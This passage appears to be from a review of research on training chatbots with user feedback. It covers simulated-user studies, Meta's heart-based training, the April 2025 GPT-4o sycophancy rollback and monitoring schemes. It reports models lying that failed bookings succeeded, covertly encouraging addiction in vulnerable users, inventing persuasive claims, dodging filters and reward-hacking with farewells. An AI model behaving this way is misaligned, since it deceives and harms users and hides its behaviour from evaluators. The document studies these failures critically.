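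This result depends less on human psychology than the others do. Any customer who believes a booking has gone through will be more satisfied, at least until they learn otherwise, so if the company collects ratings at the end of the chat, it will get a good rating for the lie. The simulated tool fails every time, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A real tool would fail less often, giving a model fewer chances to learn the lie, but each failure would create the same incentive. The company could remove that incentive fairly easily, because its own records show whether a booking exists.

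The advice setting is harder to defend. Simulated users who do the risky thing enjoy it and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Some people may enjoy their first cigarette, but many would feel sick and blame the chatbot.

### Finding the vulnerable 2%

Most people who ask for help with an addiction presumably don't want a chatbot to encourage it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population, in which vulnerable users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged their addiction and the other users preferred sound advice. The model could read notes on each user's background and character, which described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

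Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An invented set of ratings shows why targeting pays:

| | Vulnerable user (2%) | Other user (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give sound advice | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Always encourage the habit | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourage only vulnerable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

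Encouraging every user would sharply lower the average rating, so a model that could not tell users apart would give sound advice. Encouraging only vulnerable users raises the average by just 0.1 points, which a company might not notice on a dashboard. But the training method selects the best-rated conversations. In a batch of 160, about three users would be vulnerable, and an encouraging reply to any of them would score 9 and count as a thumbs-up.

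The researchers also tried other cues, because the notes may seem to give the answer away. In one version, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage users who liked red. It learned this faster than targeting gullible users, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, and the model had to work out who was vulnerable during the conversation. It gave harmful replies to 75% of the vulnerable users and, by mistake, to 20% of the others. That version had equal numbers of each group, so it does not show how well a model would find a rare group without notes.

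Chatbots with a memory feature keep notes of this kind. The experiment cannot show that 2% of real users reward encouragement, because the researchers wrote that behaviour into the simulation. The real Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed make it plausible that some do.

### Safety data and filters

In the first of two attempts to prevent the harm, the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. The model probably learned from them to behave well in the situations they covered, while still learning from the ratings to encourage vulnerable users.

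Williams and colleagues also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, yet the model still learned to give harmful replies from the borderline cases that got through. If mild encouragement passes the filter and gets a better rating than sound advice, training pushes the model towards encouragement, and the remaining data has no examples that would teach it where to stop. Cursor had a similar problem when it discarded Composer's broken tool calls, and solved it by counting them as failures. Williams and colleagues also tried counting the filtered conversations as bad examples, but this did not clearly improve results across the settings.

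In the booking setting, the filter backfired. The model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often failed to recognise as harmful. The researchers had even told the filtering model that users could not see the tool's messages and that hiding an error was deceptive. A user who has decided against a trip has no reason to complain, so the company would probably notice this behaviour later than the lie.

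### Why the standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues then tested the trained models on three public benchmarks. Two measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They check, for instance, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests a wrong one. The third measures toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on users who rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the model's scores were indistinguishable from the original model's.

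A quiz question contains no sign that the user is gullible or likes red, so it doesn't trigger the behaviour. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker builds into a model, except that here ordinary training created it. Mixing in safety data improved the therapy model's test scores without making it much less harmful, so an evaluator who relied on the scores would have preferred that version.

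Testers could look for the behaviour in conversations like those used in training, where another language model, acting as a judge, could detect the obvious cases. But only the company has those conversations, and the judge often missed subtle steering in the booking and advice settings.

Reading the model's reasoning did not help much either. When the researchers asked the model to write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They had not trained it to reason this way, and they needed an extreme prompt to get detailed reasoning. Nobody knows how well such text reflects what determines a model's reply.

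### Larger models and another training method

A follow-up by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, replicated several of the earlier findings. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in adapted versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings. Half the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others.

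Larger models did less harm in the therapy setting (the rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84) but more harm in the advice (0.81) and politics (0.72) settings. The researchers varied the settings and traced the reversal partly to the model's role, since only the therapy setting casts it as a therapist, and partly to the cues about the user's character. The therapy notes describe that character outright, while in the other settings the model has to infer it from how the user writes, which larger models are presumably better at. A company therefore cannot assume that a larger model will be safer, or less safe, under this kind of training.

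Most of the safety tests in the study were poor predictors of which models would become harmful. The main exception was a sycophancy test in the advice setting, where models that scored as safer beforehand did much less harm.

Eshuijs and colleagues also used GRPO, which generates five replies to the same message and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model would encourage a harmful habit once in a hundred replies, a group of five has only about a 5% chance of including such a reply. Because training can only reinforce what the model already produces, its existing good behaviour gives it some protection. Picking the best conversations from a large pool, as Williams and colleagues did, makes rare harmful replies more likely to influence training. Still, five of the 11 models were versions of a single model, and language models again played all the users.

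Williams and colleagues point to a related study with real people, published by Wen and others in 2024, in which training on human judgements made models better at convincing evaluators of wrong answers. A model normally knows nothing about its evaluators, but one that learns from its own users can adapt to each of them.

### *Moloch's Bargain*

Sales are more directly tied to revenue. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users.

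In the sales task, the model read a product description from Amazon and wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated shoppers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch that most shoppers preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the shoppers' comments on both pitches. The election task used the biographies of candidates for Congress, and the social media task used news articles. In every task, the researchers instructed the model to stay faithful to its source.

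According to the paper's abstract, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Disinformation rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. The table gives the share of texts that another model, GPT-4o, flagged for each problem.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | With text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
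| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
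| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Most of the numbers went up, but Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter with text feedback, even as its posts became more popular. Some of the increases are also tiny, such as the rise in Qwen's misrepresentation from about 9 pitches to 15, which could easily be chance. El and Zou report averages over three runs, but they repeated only the grading, so the averages don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

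The gains are also smaller than they sound. A "6.3% increase in sales" means that shoppers chose the trained Llama's pitch over the original's 56.3% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. Qwen's sales hardly improved, with its trained versions winning 50.1% and 50.5% of the time, so its misrepresentation was not a trade-off for better sales. The abstract also combines results from different models, pairing Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation.

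The results also depend on the definitions. A text counts as disinformation if it contains any figure not in the source, so a post that raises a death toll from 78 to 80 counts the same as one that invents an atrocity. Phrases such as "take back" count as populism, though a candidate may sincerely want to use them. The misrepresentation is easier to object to. In one example, the model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

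When the researchers replaced the shoppers' and voters' life stories with simple demographic profiles, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

### Competition or just training?

To show that competing for an audience causes the harm, an experiment needs a comparison with models that had the same amount of training without the competition. El and Zou report no such comparison. They could have trained one copy on randomly chosen pitches and another on the losing pitches. If misrepresentation had risen just as much in those copies, the shoppers' choices could not have been the cause. Fine-tuning alone can weaken safety training, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with the audience. El and Zou do show that bigger gains usually went with bigger increases in harm, but they compare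 at most three versions of each model on each problem.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. A model plays the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and must persuade a simulated juror to convict, using only a fixed list of evidence. The reward is mainly the rise in the juror's stated probability of guilt over three exchanges, and does not depend on beating a rival. After 100 training steps with a sceptical juror, the number of invented claims per trial rose from about one to more than six.

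The trained model used false information in 73% of trials with a neutral juror, who started at 50%, and in nearly all trials with a sceptical juror, who started at 10%. The training method was the same in both cases, so fine-tuning alone cannot easily explain the gap. Competition evidently isn't necessary for this kind of harm, though rivals may worsen it by making customers harder to win.

Wei and colleagues also found that honest methods, such as logical argument, were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. The reward favoured honest methods as well as lies, but it gave the model no reason to avoid lying. Some of the false claims may not have been deliberate, since the model became worse during training at recognising claims it had invented. The best results came from combining instructions on acceptable persuasion, some training on honest examples and a penalty for dishonest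 methods. Teaching the model to detect false claims did not reliably make it more honest. One weakness of the study is that the same language model played the juror and judged which claims were false.

### Whether people prefer the trained pitches

El and Zou tested one of their trained models on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of texts about the same product, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy it. People preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The simulated shoppers had preferred it 55.9% of the time.

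This is good evidence that simulated shoppers can teach a model to write more appealing pitches, though the participants spent no money. The result is also less certain than the reported significance test suggests, because the test treats all 925 choices as independent when they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs.

This result is much weaker evidence that lying increases sales. The trained Llama misrepresented products in 2.60% of its pitches, up from 2.28% before training, or about one more pitch in 300. So small an increase can hardly explain a lead of 12 percentage points over the original's texts. Most of the appeal must have come from something else, such as a livelier style. A company might therefore keep most of the commercial gain if it filtered out the false pitches, although Williams and colleagues' booking experiment suggests that a model trained against a filter may find another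 way to mislead.

### When the proxy hurts the business

In these experiments, the harm falls on the customer or the public. A badly chosen reward can also hurt the company that chose it, as Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) found while developing SMB Bench. Their paper, *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, describes this simulation of a fruit and vegetable wholesaler that serves walk-in shoppers and six restaurants and caterers. A language model does the buying for 90 days. Every morning it checks the records, orders from suppliers and decides whether to cover shortages by buying locally, at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

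The researchers first tried to train a model on a small part of the job, restocking onions. They scored each morning's order by its estimated profit compared with that of a simple fixed rule. The scores went up, but the value of the business after 90 days went down, and the improvement in onion buying did not carry over to other simulated stores. They don't report how large the loss was. They give three reasons for it:

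- **Delivery.** Suppliers charge a fee for small orders, so the cost of ordering onions depends on what else is on the truck.
- **Age.** Onions left over from one morning affect how many the store has to mark down or throw away later.
- **Cash.** Money spent on onions is not available for other stock or for covering a restaurant's shortage.

Suppose the agent spends an extra $200 on onions and the morning's score credits that purchase with $50 in profit. The next day the store is $200 short and cannot buy the tomatoes missing from a restaurant's order. If the restaurant normally brings in $30 of profit a day and orders a third less for the remaining 60 days, the store loses $600, none of which is included in the onion score. Losses can be larger still in the simulator, where restaurants that receive 10% less than they ordered for three weeks end up cutting their orders by two thirds.

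Sales records can also mislead a buyer by understating demand when the store runs out of stock. If the store sells 9 kg of onions and then has none for half the day, customers probably wanted about 18 kg. An agent that learns from sales alone will order too little again, and the next day's sales will seem to confirm that 9 kg was right.

The problem also appears in models that were not trained on a narrow score. Bansal and colleagues ran 16 leading models in the simulator without special training, and only three, led by GPT-6 Astra, earned more on average than the fixed buying rule. The models often identified a problem in their notes and then failed to act on it. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount.

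### Rewarding the whole quarter

The researchers then rewarded profit at the end of the quarter, which accounts for delivery fees, waste and lost customers. To do this, they restarted earlier runs from a morning late in the quarter and let the model play to the end four times. They could then compare different decisions made from the same position, which a real business cannot do.

Using profit in dollars as the training signal also had a flaw. A run that crashed, for example because the model's output was too long, counted as a loss of $65,000. Each run's signal was its profit minus the average profit of the other three runs. If one run crashed and three lost $20,000 each, the average for the others was a loss of $35,000, so each surviving run received a signal of +$15,000. Training then reinforced poor decisions in the surviving runs because another run had crashed. The share of runs that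 finished fell from 100% to 69%, and the researchers consider this flaw a plausible reason.

The researchers switched to a simpler reward: 1 if a run beat the profit of an earlier run from the same position, and 0 if not. On a business it had not seen before, the trained model lost an average of $4,495 a quarter, compared with $5,984 for the untrained model. The standard error of the difference was $1,133, so training may not have affected profit. The trained model lost more than $10,000 in one of 12 quarters, compared with three of 12 for the untrained model.

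The simulator covers one kind of business, and the researchers kept only scenarios in which delayed consequences cost a careless buyer a meaningful amount, so it can't show how often a daily score would mislead a real company. The onion result is a side finding with few published details. But real wholesalers do pay delivery fees, throw away old stock and run short of cash, so the explanation doesn't depend on a language model's idea of how people behave. A real owner would also eventually see profits falling in the accounts and want to fix the problem, whereas in the pricing simulations the sellers' profits rose.

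### What simulated people leave out

El and Zou took their shoppers from an existing collection of characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. More importantly, these shoppers chose from the pitches alone and never received the product, so they couldn't discover that a watch case was not silicone, return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims. This would strengthen the incentive to be honest in real use, but only if the reward reflected returns and reviews.

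Language models may also share tastes that people lack. El and Zou note that a simulated audience may prefer texts in its own style, and a model trained on its choices would then learn that style. Real ratings are rarer and noisier than simulated ones. Williams and colleagues obtained a score for every reply, while most people never press a thumbs-up button, so a harmful habit might take much longer to emerge with real users. They tried conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm over conversations of one or two turns, which they attribute to unstable training. Their results therefore provide little evidence about slow manipulation over weeks.

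A simulator built from real behaviour can avoid some of these problems. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked with researchers at ByteDance to train a language model on the viewing histories of short-video users. The model predicts whether a person would like, share, save, dislike or comment on the next video. The team then used a fixed copy of it to train a recommender. They argue that live feedback is slow and risky, and that watching one video changes a real user's state, so another video can't be tested fairly on the same person.

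Such a simulator might make training safer, because a company could inspect a recommender for harm before anyone used it. But this one predicts engagement, so it has the same weaknesses as engagement as a proxy. Li and colleagues also leave out how creators and the platform respond to a new recommender. They tested the recommender on public review data, where it had to pick the item a person preferred from a short list, so its effect on live users is unknown.

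If people let AI assistants shop for them, as El and Zou expect, a sales agent trained with simulated shoppers will meet similar buyers in real use. A buying agent could at least compare every pitch with the product description, which the simulated shoppers could not do.

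## Chatbots trained on real users' reactions

A company with a popular chatbot can learn what pleases users from their reactions, whereas researchers who simulate users have to decide this in advance. Chai Research, Meta and OpenAI have all used these reactions to shape a chatbot, and each time the reactions improved. At Meta and OpenAI, the chatbot also got worse in ways that did not show up in the reactions.

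### Chai's longer conversations

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes an early attempt by Chai Research to learn from users' reactions. The company's app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. It trained a reward model on conversations from the app to predict, for example, whether a user would keep writing after a given reply. Without changing the chatbot's own weights, the company then had it draft four replies to each message and showed the user only the one the reward model scored highest.

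In A/B tests, this lengthened conversations by up to 70%. In a separate test, the best reward model raised retention, the share of new users still active on day 30, by 30.3%. Larger gains in conversation length did not always come with larger gains in retention. A reward model that predicted only whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention by 12.1%. Another, which predicted whether the user would accept a reply without asking for a new one, lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%.

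Neither conversation length nor how often users return measures benefit to the user. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often, but people who wish they could stop may do the same.

### Predicting hearts at Meta

People who use Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press on a reply and add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained language models to earn more of these hearts. The researchers argue that the paid annotators who normally rate a model's answers follow written guidelines and may not want what ordinary users want. But users add hearts to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages.

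The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts had a stronger link with retention. When the share of hearts on a new user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation doesn't show that hearts cause retention, since people who enjoy chatbots will probably both send hearts and come back. The link also matters little at realistic rates. If the share is counted over all replies, raising the share of hearts from 0.10% to 0.13% would go with about 0.02% higher odds of staying.

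Meta then trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts. The model reads up to ten turns of a conversation and estimates the chance that the latest reply will get a heart. It scores a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

To test whether it could also predict users' reactions to a whole chatbot, the researchers used ten language models that Meta had already tried on users. They had each model answer the same 10,000 prompts, averaged each model's predicted scores, and compared the averages with the change in hearts in the live tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

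Meta can therefore estimate before a release whether a new model will get more hearts. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block models predicted to get fewer, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. But this rule could also block a model that the company had deliberately made less gushing.

### What the hearts cost

None of those ten models had been trained to raise the predicted score. The researchers next trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, using separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Every version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version wrote four replies to each prompt, and training favoured the one with the best score. A penalty kept each version from changing too much during training.

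Meta then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The table combines results from this live test and Meta's offline tests.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
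| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%) and by 28% with the larger one (about 19% to 37%). The intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one person may send many, so the true uncertainty is somewhat greater.

Han and colleagues put the losses in helpfulness at 4% and 16%, but percentages of this score are hard to interpret because it has no natural zero. The helpfulness model learned from pairs of answers. Under the usual formula for such models, if one answer scores *d* points more than another, annotators would prefer it with probability

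1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)).

The 0.25-point gap between the first and last versions implies that annotators would prefer the version trained without hearts in about 56 cases out of 100, where 50 would be a tie. This loss is modest but noticeable, so the claim in the paper's introduction that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" is too generous.

The safety results are less clear. Both versions trained on hearts gave about 13 or 14 more unsafe replies per 1,000 test prompts than the version without hearts, and tripling the weight on hearts did not make this worse. The increase probably occurred because the reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since users rarely send a heart when they are refused help with something dangerous. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so the researchers left them in and relied on the safety reward to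 compensate. It seems to have done so only in part.

### "Bye! Sending Love!"

The version with the largest weight on hearts also learned to say goodbye too often. When one user typed gibberish several times, the chatbot replied with another farewell each time. The researchers consider this reward hacking and give "Bye! Sending Love!" as a typical phrase.

The habit arose because people often send a heart at the end of a conversation to say thank you. Suppose somebody gets four useful answers about a job application and then thanks the chatbot, which replies "You're welcome, bye!" and receives a heart. In the data, the goodbye counts as a success and the four answers as failures. A reward model trained on many such conversations will learn to predict hearts for goodbyes, even though the users were thankful for the earlier answers.

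Training on users' reactions does not always produce a chatbot that tries to hold people's attention, and much depends on when people react. Meta's two versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Chai's reward had the opposite effect, because it favoured replies that kept people writing. Cursor's Composer had learned to ask too many questions.

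The extra goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% gain. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. If the same was true in the live test, the extra goodbyes would have raised the number of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rest presumably came from the chatbot's tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

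The reward model gave a high score to one reply that included the words "know you're loved". A warmer tone may be an improvement for someone who wants company, but it could also make bad advice more welcome. The reward would not reflect the difference, because the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

The reward model could still predict hearts reasonably well after training had targeted its score. In the two versions trained on hearts, its average score rose by about 18% and 33%, and actual hearts rose by 10% and 28%. But the connection between getting a heart and having been useful weakened, and the reward model's correlation of 0.95 with hearts does not measure that connection.

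With the smaller weight, there was no visible repetition, though goodbyes still became almost three times as common. Han and colleagues suggest that future training could count hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. Training would then reward a goodbye when the user was about to leave, but not in reply to gibberish.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta studied the side effects of its training in an experiment, while OpenAI discovered those of its own training after releasing an update to everyone who used GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The release began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day.

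The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and also changed ChatGPT's memory and how up to date its information was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give honest criticism or praise. The criticism scores 8 on the main reward and the praise scores 5, but in users' ratings the criticism scores 5 and the praise 9.

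| Weight on users' ratings | Honest criticism | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| 35% | 6.95 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

If the weight on ratings starts at 20%, criticism still scores higher than praise after one change adds 15 percentage points, but praise scores higher after a second change of the same size. An engineer who tested each change separately would have seen honest answers both times. OpenAI has not published the weights it used, and its other changes may have worked differently, for instance by giving the model more personal details to agree with. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

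The resulting model flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user jokingly asked whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

OpenAI's checks before release had mostly looked good. None of its offline tests were designed to measure sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Users in the A/B test liked the model, and OpenAI chose to rely on these favourable results over its testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

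By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough complaints and other signs to act. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Return visits and the decision to release

The favourable A/B results included an increase in daily return visits, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported. OpenAI had been tracking how often people used ChatGPT since early 2023, which was controversial within the company at first. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

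There is evidence that OpenAI considered return visits when it chose which version to release, but none that it used them as a reward in training. A company that chooses releases this way can truthfully say that it does not train a model to increase engagement and still end up with a more engaging one.

Users' choices had also influenced GPT-4o before the April update. ChatGPT sometimes shows a person two answers and asks which is better. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of millions of these choices a day, according to passages from *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) quoted in ziyunli's notes. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, and some staff warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. But users liked GPT-4o so much that engineers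 kept relying on these signals in later updates.

This may partly explain why going back one version did not remove the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was also sycophantic, but OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the time that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

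### One release, not continual learning

The April update was a discrete release, and Meta's three models were also fixed while people used them. Neither case shows what would happen to a chatbot that learned continuously from its users for months.

The incident also cannot show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed it on giving too much weight to conversations that users liked. OpenAI's published account is more cautious, saying that its early assessment was that each of the changes may have played a part. To isolate the effect of the ratings, the company would have had to train otherwise identical models with and without them, as Meta did with hearts.

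But the incident does show that real users can prefer a chatbot that the company itself considers worse, and that an A/B test can make it look like an improvement. The same could happen in continual learning, where each update depends on similar reactions and testers have less time to object.

A further risk is that users might not notice if an agent became slightly more flattering with every update. The March version was already too flattering, but OpenAI withdrew only the April version, after the flattery had become so blatant that people mocked it. Users noticed the April change within two days, but that change was sudden.

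### Who is missing from the averages

The people most harmed by the flattery may not have been among the users who complained about it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of these cases fell outside the few days of the April update, and they do not show how often ChatGPT caused or worsened a crisis. But in some cases, people kept returning for many hours a day while their condition deteriorated, which would count as success under a retention metric.

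Before the update, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used it more. Either way, heavy use was not good evidence that someone was doing well.

After releasing a newer model, GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people, but an A/B test with 100,000 users per version would include only about 70 of them in each group. If a new version made all 70 worse and the other 99,930 users slightly more satisfied, the average rating would go up. Language models trained on simulated users had learned to exploit a vulnerable minority, but a company can miss serious harm to a small group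 even if its model has not learned to do this.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, based on testers' judgement even when A/B results looked good. It planned to let some volunteers try certain models before release, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

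OpenAI also changed how it used feedback, promising in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could reduce the chatbot's reward for flattery that people tire of, but it can also reward the chatbot for making users dependent on it.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares more about whether people have done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that its goal is not to hold their attention. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, for instance when ChatGPT books a doctor's appointment. The company also began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions.

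The same document states that OpenAI rejects some engagement metrics but tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. Return visits are a better measure than time spent, since a person who gets a quick answer and leaves satisfied may well return tomorrow. But the flattering version had also done well on this measure in April. The policy also relies on the idea that people who get real help will subscribe for the long term, so that the company's interests match theirs. This is plausible for somebody who uses ChatGPT to understand lab results, but less so for somebody who pays because they feel unable to stop using it.

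### Pressure to be liked

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Outside researchers found it better at recognising mental health problems, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

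In a December memo to staff, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*. He also argued that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, a public ranking based on which of two answers people prefer. Tangermann takes this to mean that the company would pursue engagement even if that made its models more sycophantic. This reading goes further than the quoted words, which could also mean correcting for people's liking for flattery. A target for daily users does not show that OpenAI trained its models on return visits, but it gives staff a reason to prefer versions that bring people back.

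OpenAI also considered complaints about coldness when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to Fortune (2026), users of these models can choose a style such as "friendly" and adjust how warm the chatbot is. Some people still begged Altman not to shut down GPT-4o. Their attachment is a reason to take their wishes seriously, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4o was good for them. Many may have just preferred a warmer style. Letting people choose a tone at least makes that preference explicit, whereas training on ratings can change the tone for everyone, including people who never rated anything.

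American states are now examining these decisions. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued the company on 14 October. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that Arizona accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to simulate compassion and encourage prolonged engagement, including among minors. OpenAI points to its safeguards and says it continues to strengthen them. The courts have not yet ruled on the claims.

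## Monitoring and rollback for a model that keeps changing

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o because that version was a single release with a known predecessor. Withdrawing a bad version is harder when a model learns continually. Cursor can release a new checkpoint of Composer every five hours. If the outcome that matters, such as whether a programmer cancels a subscription, takes 28 days to appear, then at that rate about 134 versions would ship before the company knew the outcome for the first one. A programmer who cancels may have used dozens of them.

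No single check can catch both a crash that shows up in seconds and a change in behavior that develops over months, so several are needed. Most of these checks come from ordinary software engineering, and companies have published little about using them on language models that learn continually.

| Part of the scheme | What it can catch | Published evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before each update | Known faults that show at once | In use, including at Cursor |
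| Staged release | Faults that appear only in live use | In use for software and prediction models |
| Automatic stop rule | Fast, measurable failures | In use for errors and delays, proposed for changes in behaviour |
| Guardrail metrics | Damage to things the reward leaves out | In use |
| Frozen reference model | Slow change over many updates | Proposed |
| Cap on drift | Large departures from the last fully tested version | Proposed |
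| Long-term holdout group | Effects that take months | In use for advertising |

### Tests before each update

*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, recommends testing every update on two sets of requests. One set stays the same, so that engineers can compare versions. The other is new each time and differs from earlier data, which helps to expose a version that does well only on familiar requests. The framework also includes a simple measure of how much an update has changed the system:

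*D* = Pr[ *g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*) ]

Here *x* is a request and *g*ₜ(*x*) is what version *t* does with it, such as answering, declining, passing it to a human or authorising an action. If 12 of 2,000 test requests get a different outcome after an update, *D* is 0.6%, and engineers know which 12 to read. Some of the changes may be improvements. But *D* misses any change that leaves the type of outcome the same. For example, if a chatbot used to criticise a weak business plan and now praises it, *D* counts no change because the chatbot answered both times. *RADE* therefore also scores the answers separately.

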